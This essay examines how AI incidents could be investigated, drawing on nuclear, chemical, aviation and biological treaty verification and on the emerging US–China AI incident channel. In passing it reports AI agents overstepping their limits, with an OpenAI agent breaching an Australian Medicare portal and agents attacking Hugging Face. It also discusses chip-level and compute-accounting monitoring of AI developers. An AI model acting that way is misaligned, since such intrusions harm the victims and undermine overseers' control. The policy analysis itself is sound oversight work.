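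In October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, wrote an open letter calling for a body that would set containment standards and publish a register of serious incidents. The Hungarian news site Infostart reports that they consider voluntary commitments insufficient. Its account doesn't mention investigative powers, so the letter supports outside oversight more clearly than it supports an AI equivalent of the transportation board. Yann LeCun, also an AI pioneer, declined to sign because he thinks the incidents mainly reflect engineering mistakes rather than an existential threat to humanity. His view is still compatible with wanting a board, since the transportation board spends much of its time on engineering mistakes.

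The best argument against a board is that the government would struggle to staff it. The transportation board has about 400 employees and still relies on the parties' experts. The US government's AI centre, CAISSI, hired a director in April and dismissed them within days, and the replacement left after a few months, according to América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, a Spanish version of an Associated Press story. Computing would be expensive too. Developers disclosed roughly 30 cases between July and October, a rate of about 90 a year. If each needed $400,000 of computing, as at OpenAI, the total would be $36 million a year, more than three times CAISSI's budget. A board would have to investigate a few cases fully and spot-check developers' investigations of the rest.

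Politicians might also interfere with investigations. Critics of CAISSI's informal reporting to the White House fear that officials could alter or suppress its findings to please the industry. A board with fixed terms and members from both parties would be better protected, though not completely. In 2025 President Trump dismissed Alvin Brown, a member of the transportation board, before his term ended.

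Official investigations are also slow. The one into the missing bolts took more than 17 months, and in that time an AI developer would probably replace the model under investigation several times. But 32 days after the accident, the Board published a preliminary report stating that the bolts were missing. An AI board could work to the same timetable if it had the power to copy the model and its logs in the first few days.

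## What treaty-based verification adds, and what it costs

An American investigation board could copy a model in San Francisco, but it would need the Chinese government's consent to enter a data centre in Beijing. Governments usually grant one another such access by treaty.

Most treaties of this kind provide for *verification*, in which a body authorised under binding international law checks that states keep their obligations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the tools for this as giving one party more confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. Incident investigators, by contrast, start from an event and try to find out what happened and why, whether or not anybody broke a rule.

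Suppose a treaty required states to make their developers keep the transcript of every agent run for a year. Inspectors could ask for the transcripts of 50 runs, picked at random from a list the developer had filed earlier. If 5% of all transcripts were missing, the chance of finding at least one missing would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. The inspectors would then know that the developer had broken the rule, but not what its agents had done. An investigator could also use a surviving transcript to explain a break-in completely without finding any violation of the treaty.

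### Counting nuclear material

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, requires states without nuclear weapons to let the IAEA check that they aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. Each state declares its material and facilities. Inspectors audit the accounts, weigh and sample the material, and install seals and cameras that keep working between visits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft AI treaty with notes on earlier ones, counts more than 700 declared facilities under IAEA monitoring.

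The accounting rests on a simple sum:

unaccounted material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 400 kg of plutonium, receives 90 kg, ships 70 kg and ends with 418.5 kg, then 1.5 kg is unaccounted for. With a measurement uncertainty of ±2 kg, the gap could easily be an error. With ±0.5 kg, the plant's operator has to explain it. The IAEA assumes somebody could make a bomb from 8 kg. At a plant that handles eight tonnes a year with an uncertainty of 1%, inspectors can't rule out the loss of 80 kg by accounting alone, so they also need the seals and cameras.

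North Korea is the best example of a check that turned into an investigation. In 1992 it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation two years earlier. Inspectors wiped surfaces at the plant, and laboratories dated the plutonium on the wipes from its radioactive decay, much as nuclear forensics experts do with smuggled material. The results pointed to at least three operations in different years, so the inspectors had to reconstruct the plant's history. When the IAEA demanded access to two suspected waste sites in 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. Verification had exposed the false declaration but could not stop the programme. North Korea suspended its withdrawal, then left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

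IAEA inspectors regularly checked declared nuclear material at Iraq's Tuwaitha research centre but missed the country's nuclear weapons programme, part of which was in other buildings at the same site. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed the programme, the IAEA drew up the *Additional Protocol* of 1997. A state that accepts it also declares its uranium mines, related research and the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit places beyond those holding declared material at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site, and can take environmental samples there. The state may hide commercial secrets as long as inspectors can still answer the question that prompted the visit.

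More than 140 states have brought the Additional Protocol into force, though no state is required to. Iran applied it voluntarily from 2003 to 2006 and again from 2016 to 2021, and stopped each time as its dispute with other governments worsened. Even for ordinary inspections, the IAEA did not settle on a model agreement until 13 years after its founding, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025).

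### Chemical weapons and graded laboratories

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans a whole class of weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague checks compliance. In *routine inspections*, its staff visit declared factories that make or use certain chemicals and compare what they find with the declarations. The OPCW also watched its members destroy all the chemical weapons they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes, which they finished doing in July 2023.

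Any member can demand a *challenge inspection* anywhere in another member's territory, including at undeclared sites. The OPCW's executive council has 12 hours to block an abusive request by a three-quarters majority. The accused state cannot refuse the inspection, but it can cover equipment and turn off computer screens. It can also keep inspectors out of the site for up to 108 hours after they reach the country, which is ample time to alter a server's logs if nobody outside holds hashes of them.

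There is no public record of any member using this power. An accuser might have to reveal its intelligence sources, would be embarrassed if the inspectors found nothing, and could expect a challenge in return. Defenders say that the threat alone deters cheating. That may be true, but the lack of recorded challenges doesn't prove it, because members may simply be afraid to use the power.

The OPCW's laboratory system is the part of treaty-based verification that AI investigators could copy most easily. The OPCW regularly sends laboratories test samples with small amounts of relevant chemicals hidden in them. Each laboratory has 15 days to identify the chemicals and document its evidence. A laboratory fails if it reports a chemical that isn't there. To qualify for real cases, a laboratory needs at least two A grades and a B in its last three tests. In a real case, the OPCW splits the sample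 between at least two qualified laboratories and adds blank samples as a control.

AI exercises could start out anonymous, like those of the nuclear forensics group, and add a graded test once the organisers understand which mistakes matter.

In 2018, after somebody poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury, Britain asked the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to analyse the poison. Qualified laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the nerve agent, but the OPCW didn't say who had made it. Later that year, OPCW members voted, over Russia's objections, to let its staff identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. In 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights.

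### Who leads an air accident investigation

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the nuclear and chemical treaties as the strongest precedents for binding rules on AI. For investigating incidents, Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, is more useful. It contains very little verification. It settles in advance who investigates when an aircraft from one country crashes in another:

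- The state where the accident happened leads, but it can delegate the work.
- The states that registered, designed and built the aircraft, and the state where its operator is based, can each appoint a representative with advisers. They may visit the scene, examine the wreckage and see the evidence.
- A state whose citizens died can send an expert, who has narrower rights.

The lead state should issue a preliminary report within 30 days and a final one within 12 months if possible. If the final report takes longer, the lead state should publish an interim statement on each anniversary of the accident. The other participating states have 60 days to comment on the draft, and the lead state must either change the text or, if those states wish, attach their comments. As with the US transportation board, the investigation's sole purpose is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame.

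In March 2019 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia and killed 157 people. Ethiopia led the investigation and had the flight recorders read in France. American investigators took part because Boeing designed and built the aircraft. The final report came out in December 2022, far more than 12 months after the crash. The Americans agreed that Boeing's flight-control software played a central part, but thought the report neglected the crew's actions. They also complained that Ethiopia had left out their latest comments, and published those comments themselves.

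Nobody punished Ethiopia for the delay, and such delays are common. The International Air Transport Association, which represents airlines, found that states had published final reports on fewer than 60% of the accidents from 2018 to 2023. States can also opt out of a standard in the annex by notifying the convention's governing body. Even so, the rules gave American and French investigators a right to take part, and Ethiopia could not withdraw that right when they disagreed.

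Aviation's rule about which country leads an investigation would work poorly for AI incidents. After a crash, the wreckage and recorders are usually in the country that leads. When an OpenAI agent breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, the harm was in Australia, but the transcripts and the model were in the United States. Under the aviation rule, Australia would have led the investigation with almost none of the evidence. A better rule would have the developer's home state and the victim's state lead jointly, and require the developer's state to copy the records within days.

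### The inspections that biology never got

The Biological Weapons Convention has banned biological weapons since 1975 but has no inspectors. After signing it, the Soviet Union, one of the three governments that kept the treaty's official documents, secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history.

In 1995 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol that would add declarations, visits to laboratories and investigations of suspected violations. They had a nearly complete text when the United States rejected it in July 2001. American officials said the protocol wouldn't catch cheats and would put defence work and confidential business information at risk. The members' review conference that December collapsed after the United States moved to end the negotiations.

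*Domestic frontier AI regulation* notes that the American drug industry lobbied against the protocol in the 1990s for fear of losing trade secrets. It is hard to say how much this mattered, since the government had its own military reasons for opposing the protocol. Chemical companies also have secrets, but their American trade association helped design the chemical inspections and supported that treaty. Their secrets were easier to protect because inspectors at a chemical plant look for significant quantities of listed substances, and can often do so without learning the recipe. At a drug plant, the same fermenter can grow a vaccine or a weapon, and a few stolen cells can be very valuable.

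AI resembles biology more than chemistry in both respects. The same chips can train a harmless model or a dangerous one, and anyone who leaves with a copy of the weights has the product. Developers who fear inspections therefore have a stronger case against them than chemical companies did, and would probably lobby at least as hard.

### Seismologists and inspectors without a treaty

Some international bodies have agreed on procedures before a treaty obliged states to follow them, or without any such treaty. In 1976 a disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts to work out how to detect underground nuclear tests. Its members came from both sides of the Cold War and worked by consensus. They left governments to decide whether a given level of detection was good enough for a treaty.

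The group ran three worldwide trials. In 1984, stations in 37 countries measured earthquakes and exchanged basic figures, such as the time and strength of each signal, over the weather services' telegraph network. In 1991, the stations also exchanged full recordings. Centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington combined these into lists of events and then tried to reconcile their results. The last trial began in January 1995, while diplomats were negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in September 1996. The trial's data centre became the prototype for the treaty's.

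The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty still isn't in force, because several states that must ratify it haven't. Its monitoring network works anyway and detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. If scientists had waited for the treaty to take effect, the network might not exist.

The UN Secretary-General has a mechanism for investigating the suspected use of chemical or biological weapons. The General Assembly requested it in 1987, and experts then wrote guidelines on collecting samples, keeping custody of them and interviewing witnesses. Governments nominate specialists and laboratories to a standing roster. Any UN member can ask for an investigation.

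On 20 March 2013, Syria asked the UN Secretary-General to investigate an attack near Aleppo the day before. Within a week, he chose a Swedish scientist, Åke Sellström, to lead the team. But Syria argued with the UN over which sites the team could visit, and the inspectors didn't enter the country until 18 August. Three days later, while they were staying in Damascus, rockets carrying sarin hit Ghouta, a nearby suburban area. Syria let them into Ghouta on 26 August. They interviewed survivors, took blood, urine and soil samples, and sent them to laboratories that had passed the OPCW's tests. On 16 September, 26 days after the Ghouta attack, they reported "clear and convincing evidence" that somebody had fired surface-to-surface rockets containing sarin.

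The team had no mandate to say who had fired the rockets. Its report gave the directions from which two of them had come, and outsiders traced those directions back to a Syrian military base. Later estimates of the rockets' range cast doubt on whether they came from that base, but publishing the measurements was still right because it let others test the accusation.

The guidelines and the roster made the inspectors quick and credible once they were inside, but did not help them gain access. The inspectors were let in only after five months of argument and then a massacre.

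### Consensus and treaty compared

| | Consensus body | Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Right of entry | None: the host decides each time | Legal duty to admit inspectors, with limits; two hours' notice in some nuclear cases |
| Trigger | A member asks for help, or the group schedules an exercise | A routine schedule, a discrepancy, another state's demand or the accident itself |
| Consequences of refusal | Embarrassment, and perhaps fewer invitations | A finding of non-compliance, loss of votes or referral to the UN Security Council, where a permanent member can veto sanctions |
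| Confidentiality | Members share what they choose | Inspectors have a legal duty of secrecy, but members can't simply withhold everything |
| Time to set up | Months for a first meeting, years for good guidelines | About 17 years for the chemical treaty, from working group to entry into force |
| Ease of revision | At the next meeting, if nobody sustains an objection | Usually slow: members first changed the chemical treaty's lists in 2019, after 22 years |
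| Exit | Stop attending | Formal notice: three months for the NPT, a year for the Chicago Convention |

The main benefit of a treaty is the right of entry, which the experts in Syria lacked. The slow process of revising a treaty would hurt AI rules most. A treaty could avoid this by setting out the duties to preserve evidence and admit investigators in its main text and leaving the technical details to an annex that experts can amend, as aviation already does.

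Verification is also expensive. The IAEA spends roughly €150 million a year on nuclear safeguards, and the OPCW's whole budget is about €80 million. Either sum is several times the budget of the US government's AI centre.

Treaties bind states, so no developer could sign one. Each state would have to pass laws that bind its own companies, and may weaken the rules in doing so. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect for the United States in April 1997, but Congress didn't pass the necessary law until October 1998, and inspections of American chemical companies began only in 2000. The law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, although the treaty contains no such exception. The Senate also insisted that no sample taken in the United States could go to a laboratory abroad. Congress would probably attach similar exceptions for model weights to an AI treaty.

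### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China, home to most of the leading developers, have so far agreed on much less than inspections. In New York on 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials. He kept chip export controls out of the proposal, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the two countries held their first AI dialogue as part of the same round of trade talks.

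After President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Washington that week, both governments announced a "bilateral communication channel". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are nearly identical, except that the White House refers to "SI incidents" and China to "AI incidents". The Russian state news agency Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that Bessent said on 10 November that the governments were establishing a direct channel so that either could promptly warn the other about serious incidents. His wording suggests that the channel wasn't yet working.

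EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that neither the US nor the Chinese government has said publicly who would answer a message or what would follow an alert. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether an "incident" means a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash. The researcher Christopher LaRoche worries about AI agents breaking into sensitive infrastructure in the other country, because it is unclear how either government would assure the other that the break-in wasn't a deliberate attack.

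A message saying "our agent did this by accident" is weak evidence on its own, because a deliberate attacker would send the same message. It would be more convincing if it came with the agent's instructions, the times and addresses of its actions, and hashes of the full transcripts, and if the victim's experts could check these against their own logs. Technical experts from both countries could agree on what such a message should contain without deciding anything about inspections or chips.

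The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent later said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. As it stands, nobody can verify the agreement. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that Xi also called for closer communication on AI safety risks.

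The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News said in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the next AI dialogue between the US and China would take place on 27 November. Neither government appears to have published an account of it. The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

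The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident is a good precedent for turning such a channel into a treaty quickly. Governments negotiated it within five months of the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986, and it was in force by the end of October. It requires a state to report an accident whose radiation could cross a border, including the time, exact location and likely cause. States accepted it quickly because it required notification but not inspections. An AI version could list the facts that a warning must contain, but it would have the same main weakness, which is that nobody checks whether a state has failed to report an incident.

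Scientists from the two countries have gone further than their governments in joint statements. Prominent Chinese and Western researchers have signed these at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings that began in 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed "red lines", including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval. In Venice that September, they called on states to prepare jointly for emergencies and to fund research on verification. These researchers could found an expert group on investigations, but their statements set out principles and contain no procedure for preserving a log.

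### What inspectors could check about AI

Most proposals for verifying an AI treaty start with chips, because large data centres are hard to hide and use a lot of electricity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a draft treaty under which states would move nearly all advanced AI chips into monitored facilities. The draft is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which takes far more control than investigating incidents would.

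*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six largely independent layers of checks, so that a state would have to defeat several to cheat. One uses functions built into the chips, others use separate devices attached to them, and the rest rely on people, such as whistleblowers. One check works like nuclear material accounting. Secured chips would repeat parts of the declared work to confirm it, and sensors such as power meters would estimate whether the declared work accounts for everything the data centre did.

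Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, which can provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the operator declares 5 million for training, 1.6 million for serving customers and 0.3 million idle, then 0.3 million chip-hours, or about 4%, are unaccounted for. Inspectors could ask what happened to them.

Accounting for computing use would be a useful check on secret training, but it would have missed every incident of 2026. While OpenAI's agents were attacking Hugging Face, the accounts would have listed their computing as an internal test and shown no discrepancy. A treaty that only limited computing would therefore give investigators little help, and they would need it to cover records too.

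Arms control experts have solved problems that at first looked impossible. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked identical in its canister. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how experts built a detector that distinguished the two missiles by the neutrons from their different warheads. It argues that AI has no equivalent method for detecting harmful outcomes in advance, because there is no physical quantity that any trained expert can measure against an objective standard. This is right about a model's behaviour but too pessimistic about evidence, since any expert can check whether a file matches a hash.

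Simple visits could also provide much of the verification. Scher and Thiergart think physical access can often substitute for technical methods that don't exist yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates data centre inspections as feasible now, but warns that they need many people and can't provide continuous monitoring. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests trying the methods on export controls first, where they would be useful immediately. But China regards those controls as hostile, so methods first used to enforce them might be hard to present as neutral later.

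*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of such methods, doesn't examine how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, or what should happen after someone detects a violation. It acknowledges that legal and commercial obstacles may matter before technical ones do, and the failed biological protocol suggests that they will.

### Do expert groups prepare treaties or delay them?

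Supporters of expert groups can point to the seismologists, who had a tested system ready when the politics changed. Chemists did the same on a smaller scale. Finnish scientists began organising comparison tests between laboratories in 1989, four years before the chemical treaty opened for signature, and the OPCW's graded tests developed from them. In both cases diplomats could negotiate over methods they knew would work. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds a similar argument among researchers who think that expert communities and openness can help where formal verification is unattainable.

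Critics say that a government that doesn't want a treaty can support an expert group instead and call that progress. There is some evidence for this in the seismologists' history. In 1982 the Reagan administration refused to resume talks on a complete test ban but let American scientists continue in the Geneva group, whose work didn't commit the administration to anything. The biological treaty is a stronger example. After the protocol collapsed, the treaty's members agreed to hold yearly meetings where experts discussed topics such as laboratory security. The meetings had no power to negotiate, and the treaty still has no inspectors.

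Experts' findings can also weaken the case for a treaty. In 1958, scientists from East and West agreed that about 170 monitoring posts could detect fairly small nuclear explosions. A few months later, new data from the United States suggested that explosions would be harder to tell from earthquakes than the scientists had thought. The dispute over inspections that followed was one reason the partial test ban of 1963 did not cover underground tests.

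The experts in these cases determined how much was ready when governments finally wanted to act, but they did not decide the outcome. The test ban had to wait for the end of the Cold War, and the biological protocol failed because a powerful government opposed it. Expert groups probably caused less delay than their critics think, since governments that want to avoid a treaty have plenty of other excuses.

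There is little risk at present that an expert group would delay an AI treaty, because a treaty is unlikely anyway. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", The Straits Times reported. The risk of delay is greater for domestic laws. California's legislators are considering proposals now, and a developer that opposes them could cite a voluntary procedure as proof that legislation is unnecessary. An expert group could make that argument harder to sustain by publishing, every year, which records its members had requested and which developers had refused to provide them.
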